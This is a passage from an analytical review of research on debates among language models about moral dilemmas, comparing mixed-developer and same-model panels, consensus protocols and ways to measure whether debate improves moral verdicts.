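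Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat the values that one model takes over from another as a sign of which arguments were convincing, but the verdict may also determine the values. A model that clears the poster has to explain why the poster was entitled to refuse something, and personal boundaries are an obvious reason to give, whether or not that argument changed its verdict. The labels are also noisy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the same explanations twice, the overlap was only 0.64, and its overlap with a human annotator was 0.53. An overlap of 0.48 between two models is therefore quite close to what two readers get when they label the same text.

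### No copies to compare with

Sachdeva and van Nuenen later added DeepSeek-V3.2 in both formats, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in parallel debates. DeepSeek ruled against the other party in about 91% of its verdicts whichever model it faced, an even stronger preference than GPT's. Each added model debated only GPT, Claude or Gemini. No model in the study debated a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether two copies of Claude would have settled more or fewer of their disagreements than Claude and GPT did.

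The closest substitute is a set of runs where GPT, Claude and Gemini each judged all 1,000 dilemmas alone, three times. Readers can compare each model's verdicts in these runs with its first verdicts in the parallel debates, which it gave before reading anything from its opponent.

| Model | Same verdict alone and in the first round (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT | 85–87 |
| Claude | 71–78 |
| Gemini | 53–54 |

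For each mixed pair, first-round agreement was 10 to 16 points lower than the average of the two models' agreement with themselves. This suggests that mixing developers produces more initial disagreement than using copies of one model, as ReConcile's mixed panel did on factual questions. The true difference could well be larger, because the solo runs used a different prompt and two copies with the same prompt would probably agree more often.

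The debate prompt affected Gemini the most. When Gemini answered alone, it blamed the other party in 27% of cases and both parties in 25%. With the debate prompt, before it had read any other model's answer, those shares were 51% and 7%. Its verdicts with that prompt matched its solo verdicts about as often as they matched GPT's, so telling a model that it is in a debate can change its judgment as much as replacing it with a competitor's model.

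These results don't show how copies of the same model would respond to one another. Two copies of GPT would probably start with few disagreements, but given GPT's inertia, they might leave most of them unresolved. Two copies of Gemini could start with more disagreements and resolve nearly all of them. Comparisons between pairs are also somewhat uncertain because Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. In the first round, GPT blamed the other party in 78.8% of cases when paired with Claude and 84.9% when paired with Gemini, although it had not yet read anything from either model.

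### Copies of one model become more willing to accept harm

Debate can shift moral judgments in a consistent direction even when all the participants are copies of the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had models rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each model either answered alone or discussed the dilemma with one or two copies of itself for six rounds, after which every copy gave a final rating in private.

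In one dilemma, a doctor in an occupied country will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one of them over. Two copies of a model discussed whether choosing a child would be acceptable. The first rated the choice 2 and the second rated it 3. They then moved to 4 and 5, and both ended the discussion at 6. In private, one copy went up to 7 and the other stayed at 6. In nearly every message, each praised the other's reasoning and gave the same considerations a little more weight, especially the parent's lack of a real choice.

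The shift appeared in "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct harm such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. There was no significant change in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated these effects for the six models:

| Model | Developer | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
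|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | Alibaba | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 0.57 | 1.8 |

The multiplier applies to the odds of a rating above any point on the scale. For example, if a model alone rates an act 5 or higher in 25% of cases, that share would rise to 63% with Gemma's multiplier and to 37% with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. Across all the models, groups of two and three shifted by about the same amount.

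Discussion may not be the only cause of the shift. The models that answered alone wrote a single response, while those in a group had a long exchange whose stated goal was consensus. In their accuracy experiments, Bertalanič and Fortuna had a single copy reconsider its own answer for six rounds, but Keshmirian and colleagues did not run this control. It would show whether the shift requires another participant or only more text about the dilemma.

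The direction of the shift also varies with the type of question. In a separate test of harmful actions, Qwen3 and QwQ again became more accepting in groups, but Qwen2.5 became less accepting. GPT-4.1 and Gemma became less accepting of harm caused by inaction. The explanation for the main shift is uncertain. The paper reports that groups showed more equal concern for strangers and friends, but its estimates on that scale are negative for five of the six models.

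None of the groups, including those in the appendices, combines different models, and Keshmirian and colleagues leave the effect of a group's makeup to future research. Their results show why a mixed group needs same-model groups for comparison. If QwQ and GPT-4.1 debated each other and their ratings shifted by about 0.63 in log-odds, that would equal the average of the shifts when each model debates copies of itself. Without that comparison, the shift could be mistaken for an effect of combining an Alibaba model with an OpenAI model.

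### From 6% to 95% consensus

The rules of a debate can also change how much the same participants agree. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had one model play three people with different interests in a dilemma: the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party. Before the debate, the model wrote a first-person account for each role, naming everyone affected, predicting the consequences of each option and stating what was uncertain. A moderator, GPT-4o mini, tried to combine the three roles' positions.

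The main tests used five scenarios designed to create conflict, including ones about a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer of self-driving cars. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o each ran every scenario ten times, for 100 planned debates. Cooper and Velásquez compared four sets of rules.

| Rules | Full consensus (%) |
|---|---|
| Roles choose from a fixed list of actions | 6 |
| Roles may also propose new actions | 9 |
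| Roles accept, reject or ask for changes to the moderator's proposal | 0 |
| Moderator adds the requested changes, then roles accept or reject | 95 |

In the third version, no role rejected the proposal, but each asked for a different change, so no debate reached full consensus. In the fourth, the moderator's new proposal addressed nearly all of the requests, and the roles could no longer ask for further changes. Both changes should increase acceptance. Cooper and Velásquez made them together, so it's unclear how much of the jump to 95% came from a better compromise and how much from limiting the roles to two options.

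The 95% is also a share of only the 82 debates that reached the final vote. The moderator didn't produce a workable proposal in the other 18, so 78 of the 100 planned debates ended in full consensus. Another 60 debates covered everyday dilemmas, with GPT-5.4-nano or Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the three roles. Of these, 22 reached agreement early and 35 did so after the final vote, which is again 95%. The paper reports this result as 100% "combined convergence", which must include some debates without full agreement.

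The four rejections in the main tests came from roles that had something to lose, such as a future pedestrian in the self-driving car scenario. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement among simulated stakeholders is not consent from real ones. A high consensus rate can also come entirely from the protocol, so any comparison between mixed and same-model panels has to keep the speaking order, prompt, available options and voting rule the same.

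### Moral arguments and factual ones

Models may also respond to disagreement differently when a question has a known answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale between two options, then showed them arguments for positions at various distances from their own. On average, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward positions at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way toward positions four or more points away.

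The pattern mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions. Three of the four models showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the suggested answer at all. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect is specific to moral judgment. But they kept only factual questions on which the models already clearly favored the right answer, so there was good reason for the answers to stay the same. A fairer comparison would use factual questions on which the models were as uncertain as they were on the dilemmas.

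If the difference replicates, results from mathematics or exam questions are a poor guide to the outcome of moral debates. On a moral question, a model would change its position more easily when its partner's view is slightly different than when it is opposed. Models from different developers might then influence each other less than copies of the same model do, because their initial views differ more.

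Wang and Koch also placed a model in a group with three copies of itself and told the copies which positions to defend. The more capable models resisted a majority if at least one copy supported them, but gave way when all three opposed them. A mixed panel could therefore change the outcome by including one model that supports a minority view, though in this experiment the support came from a prompted copy rather than another developer's model.

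Whether participants know who they are debating might also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, 2026) found that, on questions with one correct answer, models adopt wrong answers more readily from participants labeled as members of their own model family. The prompts in the Reddit debates used neutral names such as "Agent 1", so family labels can't explain GPT's resistance to Claude and Gemini.

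### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have tested both same-model and mixed panels on the same moral dilemmas. Wan and colleagues' study of political debates came fairly close, but it compared which facts the panels kept, not which positions they took.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test on social norms. It used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model reads a story and the relevant local rule, then decides whether the characters followed the rule, broke it or did neither. Ki and colleagues took seven small models and had all 21 pairs of different models debate. The two models in a pair exchanged feedback once, and if they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

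The control was self-reflection, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer. Debate with the judge beat self-reflection in 20 of the 21 pairs. Before the judge stepped in, however, both debaters did better than they had with self-reflection in only 9 pairs. The scores for Llama 3 and the small version of Gemma 2 show how much the judge can matter:

| Method | Llama 3 (%) | Gemma 2 (%) |
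|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.7 | 68.9 |
| Self-reflection | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| After debate | 66.5 | 76.7 |

The pair scored 79.7% with the judge's decisions, but the judge alone scored 79.2%. Gemma gained about 4 points more from debating Llama than from reflecting alone. No model debated a copy of itself, so the extra gain could equally come from having a different model as a partner or from having any partner. The stories also have an answer key, and the prompt supplies the rule that the answer depends on, so the test measures whether models can apply a known social norm more than whether they can settle a dispute over who was wrong.

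To measure how mixing models affects lasting disagreement, Sachdeva and van Nuenen's setup would need only three more pairs, run on the same 1,000 posts and in both formats: GPT with GPT, Claude with Claude and Gemini with Gemini. For example, if two copies of Claude left 4% of dilemmas unresolved and two copies of GPT left 12%, the average would be 8%. Claude and GPT together left 9.4% unresolved, so mixing them would have added 1.4 points. With 1,000 dilemmas, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points if the scores are treated as independent, so 1.4 points could be chance, but a difference of 5 points would be clear.

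## What could count as a gain on a contested moral question

A debate about a mathematics problem improves the result if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers can also see when a debate changes a model's verdict on a moral dilemma, but they need another standard to decide whether the change is an improvement. Several standards are possible, and the same debate can be a gain by one and a loss by another.

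### Why accuracy doesn't carry over

The usual mathematical arguments for combining models assume that each question has a correct answer. The best known is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and members err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

Suppose someone asks whether they behaved badly, and each model has a 60% chance of saying they did not. If 101 models answer independently, a majority will clear the person about 98% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 98% if the person really did nothing wrong. But if nobody can establish whether they did, we know only that voting makes the more likely verdict nearly certain.

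The theory of effective channels has the same limit. Yang and colleagues define the useful information in a panel's answers as

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

Here X is the question, Y is the correct answer, Z is everything the panel writes, and H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. Without an agreed Y, neither term has a value. If Y were the most common verdict among people, the formula would measure how well the panel predicts popular opinion. Yang and colleagues can estimate the number of channels without knowing the correct answer, but their estimate only describes how varied the responses are.

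Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may hold that even a contested dilemma has a correct verdict. On that view, a debate could make a panel more accurate. Measuring that gain would still require an answer key, and people who disagree about the dilemma would disagree about the key too. Cooper and Velásquez note that no experiment can refute a moral claim the way one can refute a scientific hypothesis.

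A realist could instead test panels on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees and hope that the results extend to harder ones. But Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models' verdicts were close to people's when people agreed with one another and diverged from them as human disagreement increased. Good results on easy dilemmas are therefore weak evidence of how panels would do on contested ones.

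### One debate, several scores

Suppose ten models judge whether someone in a story behaved acceptably. Before debate, six answer yes and four no. Afterward, all ten answer yes. Among people who read the same story, 55% answer yes and 45% no.

| Standard | Before debate | After debate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority matches the human majority | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Models that match the human majority | 60% | 100% | 40 points better |
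| Gap between the panel's split and the human split | 5 points | 45 points | 40 points worse |
| Positions that some model still holds | 2 | 1 | One lost |
| Quality of the reasons | Needs ratings | Needs ratings | Unknown |
| Same outcome with another order or protocol | Not applicable | Needs repeat debates | Unknown |

A paper could describe this debate as a large gain, no gain or a large loss, depending on which row it reported. The verdicts alone can't show whether the four models changed their answers for a good reason.

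### Matching the verdicts people give

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. The simplest such measure is the share of dilemmas on which the panel gives the most common human verdict.

This standard works poorly when people are almost evenly divided. Russo and colleagues' dataset averages 32 human judgments per dilemma. At that sample size, a 55% share has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true majority could easily be on the other side. It would take about 380 people to distinguish 55% from an even split. Even then, a panel would get full credit for agreeing with 55% of people and none for agreeing with the other 45%.

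A panel can also match the majority without considering the dilemma. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected 10,826 posts from the Reddit community that they later used for debates. In 76.4% of cases, the community's official verdict, which comes from the top-rated comment, was that the other party was to blame. A program that always gave that answer would therefore match the official verdict 76.4% of the time. A majority view also reflects only its own community and time, and many societies once accepted slavery.

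Matching the spread of human verdicts avoids treating a narrow majority as the right answer. Russo and colleagues calculate the gap for each dilemma as

Δ = |h − m|

where h is the share of people who find the behavior acceptable and m is the share of the models' answers that do. They collected as many model answers as there were human judgments. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same purpose. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In the example, Δ rises from 0.05 to 0.45 and the divergence from 0.002 to 0.27.

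Russo and colleagues also tested a council of ten models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The models answered separately, and the council's distribution was the mix of their verdicts. Its average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. This is direct evidence that combining models from different developers can bring a panel closer to the range of human opinion without debate.

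The improvement is modest, though, and the council did badly on dilemmas where people were almost evenly split. Its gap there was about 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the GPT models. Flipping a coin 32 times for each of these dilemmas would produce a gap of only about 0.1, so a panel could reach a small gap by answering at random, without any moral judgment.

A panel that reproduces the human split can also reproduce human mistakes. If many of the 45% had misread the story, a panel that moved away from their verdict after checking the facts would have improved, even though its gap increased.

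### Counting the positions that remain

Another standard is the number of distinct defensible positions that survive the debate. One can count them directly or use the entropy H of the panel's verdicts, which gives an effective number of positions:

N = exp(H)

In the example, N falls from 1.96 to 1.

Someone still has to decide which positions are defensible. Radharapu and colleagues note that people may disagree about whether a question is open at all, such as whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. They also note that a developer may want a model to take a side on some disputed questions, for example where the law differs between regions. A measure that counted every position would reward a panel for keeping a cruel or ill-informed one, and telling the models never to change their answers would guarantee a perfect score.

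Counting only the models' verdicts may also understate what a reader learns from the panel. If all ten models say yes but the final answer explains why a reasonable person might say no, the reader still sees both positions. A fair count would therefore also have to include the positions explained in the final answer.

### Rating the reasons

People could rate the explanations without knowing whether they came from a mixed panel, a same-model panel or a single model. Raters may prefer arguments for conclusions they already accept, so people on both sides of the dilemma should rate each explanation. The gain would be the mixed panel's average rating minus that of a same-model panel run under the same rules.

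MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a benchmark called MoReBench that evaluates reasoning instead of final verdicts. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts. Criteria like these make ratings more consistent, but they also build the experts' views of good moral reasoning into the score.

Cooper and Velásquez use a simpler measure. They have models count how many affected parties an answer names and how many uncertainties it states. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one affected party, and 50% to 72% stated no uncertainty. Their instructions to write a structured first-person account sharply reduced both problems.

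Those answers were also five to seven times as long. After Cooper and Velásquez adjusted for length, the improvement remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but disappeared for the two Anthropic models. Debates also produce a lot of text, so a mixed panel could name more people and uncertainties just because it writes more.

Both sides may also have similarly good reasons. Radharapu and colleagues had models argue for opposite answers, then had copies of the same models score each argument from 0 to 10. The winning and losing arguments differed by only 1.13 points on average. The copies mostly rewarded good reasoning and presentation, so a high score doesn't show that the conclusion is right.

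A model's stated reasons may not determine its verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, a later version of their debate study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026) told the models to emphasize empathy and understanding. Every model cited that value 20% to 40% more often, but the pattern of verdict changes and consensus stayed largely the same. A panel could therefore earn better ratings for empathy without changing its judgments.

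### Testing whether the result is stable

Stability is the share of dilemmas on which the panel reaches the same verdict when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the speaking order or whether the models answer in parallel or in turn. If the ten models in the example all said no when the order was reversed, the first unanimous yes would mean very little. The Reddit debates showed order effects of this kind.

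The wording of the question should vary too. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which models favored inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when two versions of a dilemma were logically equivalent. If every model in a panel has this bias, replacing one developer's model with another's won't reveal it, but reversing the question will.

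A panel that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable, so stability can't be the only measure of success. Stability is mainly useful for checking the other standards. A closer match to human verdicts or higher ratings for the panel's reasons would be much more convincing if the improvement remained when the researchers changed the order and wording.

### How much developers' models differ before debate

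Mixing models can widen the range of moral views only if the models' views already differ. In their study without debate, Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked seven models to judge all 10,826 posts and repeated the test two or three times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when two models disagree more often than expected by chance.

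| Model | Developer | Blamed the other party (%) | Agreement with itself | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 75.0 | 0.85 | |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 55.3 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic | 86.9 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | Google | 88.1 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 7B | Google | 60.8 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 1.0 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 7.6 | 0.71 | −0.48 |

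No two models agreed with each other at an alpha above 0.33, while the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.37 to 0.89. Asking a second model therefore usually adds more disagreement than asking the first one again. The second model can come from the same developer. GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 about as much as it did with PaLM 2, and Google's two models had an alpha of −0.08 with each other.

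Some of the largest differences probably reflect answering habits more than moral views. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither. Small models of that period may have had trouble applying the five verdicts. The four commercial models are better evidence of differences in moral views, and their pairwise alphas ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. Correcting the first verdicts in the later debate study for chance in a similar way gives about 0.15 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and Claude. The newer models therefore also differed considerably, although those dilemmas were chosen because people disagreed about them.

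Models from different developers also express different political views. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how positive the description's author seemed about the person.

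Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favorably than American models prompted in English did. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher. Among the American models, Google's favored people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's favored those associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to xAI's, and Meta's were closer to Google's.

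These results are harder to apply to moral debates than the Reddit verdicts are. They concern how warmly models describe politicians, not how models judge dilemmas. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models rate text. The prompt's language changed the ratings too, so asking one model in several languages might add some of the same variety.

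Models also differ in how readily they take a side. Radharapu and colleagues collected questions on which people disagree, including 43 moral dilemmas where at most 70% of annotators chose the same answer. One is whether doctors should save four patients from paralysis by taking bone marrow from a fifth, who would be left paralyzed. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on these dilemmas in three roles.

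| Model | Answering directly (%) | Judging two prepared answers (%) | Judging a debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.1 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 3.1 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

When answering directly, GPT-4o stayed neutral about twice as often as Claude. This depends partly on the prompt, since in early tests GPT-4o usually picked a side if the prompt didn't offer a neutral option.

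In the main debates, two copies of one model had to defend opposite sides, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate fails to preserve neutrality. But three of the five models declared more ties after a debate than after reading two prepared answers, so asking a model to judge may explain most of the drop in neutrality.

The researchers also had models judge debates between other models. Each judge declared ties at about the same rate whichever models debated, which the researchers take as a sign that judges keep their own stance regardless of the arguments. The tie rate can't establish that, because a judge could declare the same number of ties while choosing different winners.

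### The case for similar gains on moral questions

Panels of models from different developers seem to start with more disagreement than copies of one model do, on moral questions as well as factual ones. Someone who asks one model for advice several times may never see an objection that another developer's model would raise immediately. If varied first answers help a panel solve mathematics problems, they might also help it identify what matters in a moral dispute.

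Disagreement among models improves accuracy only when debate tends to settle on the right answer. On factual questions, researchers can check whether it does. Nobody has shown that debate tends to produce better moral verdicts, and users can see the disagreement in the models' first answers. Different starting verdicts are therefore a good reason to consult several models but a weak reason to have them debate until they agree.

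A single model can also produce more varied moral answers. Russo and colleagues told models to reason from values sampled from people's comments on similar topics, and report that this improved the match to human judgments by 64.3%. Their method used human explanations that the council of ten models lacked, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Moral arguments often depend on facts, which is a stronger reason to expect some transfer. In one Reddit post that Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied, a woman refused to go into a store to buy an emergency contraceptive for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, because she wanted her sister to learn to do such things herself. Seven models gave four different verdicts, and most of their explanations treated the errand as an ordinary lesson in independence. The top Reddit comment focused on what the sister was buying and the consequences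 of going without it.

Emergency contraception works better the sooner someone takes it, so the delay matters whatever one thinks about independence. A participant that pointed this out could give the others a good reason to change their verdicts. Factual questions like this one have known answers, so evidence from factual debates applies to them directly.

However, that evidence suggests the gains would be limited. At least one model has to notice the missing fact, and different models often miss the same things. In most of the controlled tests on factual questions, a vote did at least as well as a debate. Correcting the facts may also leave the main dispute unresolved, since people who know about the time limit can still disagree about how much the woman owes her sister.

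Researchers could test this part of the argument by inserting a false but checkable claim into each dilemma, such as a wrong time limit for a medicine, and counting how often mixed and same-model panels correct it. A higher correction rate would be an improvement in reasoning even if people still disagreed about the verdict.

### The case against

Different developers may train their models toward similar norms. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Larger models consistently gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. If this trend continues, the most capable models could become more politically alike, much as more accurate models share more of their factual errors.

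The models in Russo and colleagues' study also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A panel of models that all appeal to autonomy may agree easily while leaving out what many people would find important.

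Models can share values and still apply them differently. Two models may both value autonomy and care, but one may give more weight to a sister's independence and the other to helping her. The low agreement on the Reddit dilemmas shows that such differences are common. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. If moral differences have a similar origin, models that learned from much of the same text could still reach different verdicts. Mixing them would do more to vary the balance among familiar values than to add new ones.

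A more serious objection is that the model that revises its verdicts least may decide the outcome. In the Reddit debates, other models usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdicts when all participants answered at the same time. DeepSeek-V3.2 revised about as rarely, and in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's statistical model, each earlier speaker in a round who chose a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it too. Adding DeepSeek to a panel could therefore pull the final verdicts toward DeepSeek's own.

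A model that rarely changes its answer can help on a factual question if it is usually right, and an answer key shows whether it is. On a contested dilemma, the same behavior could reflect a well-supported view or just a tendency to repeat earlier answers. Frequent revision isn't a better sign of a gain, since Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, but also failed to reach agreement most often.

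The best reply is that a panel could use the exchange to check facts and collect objections, then report both its first and final verdicts instead of treating consensus as its result. In the example with ten models, the user would learn that the panel began with a six-to-four split, which arguments the four dissenters gave up, and why. The user would still have to decide whether the dissenters had been right to give in, but would have the information needed to judge.
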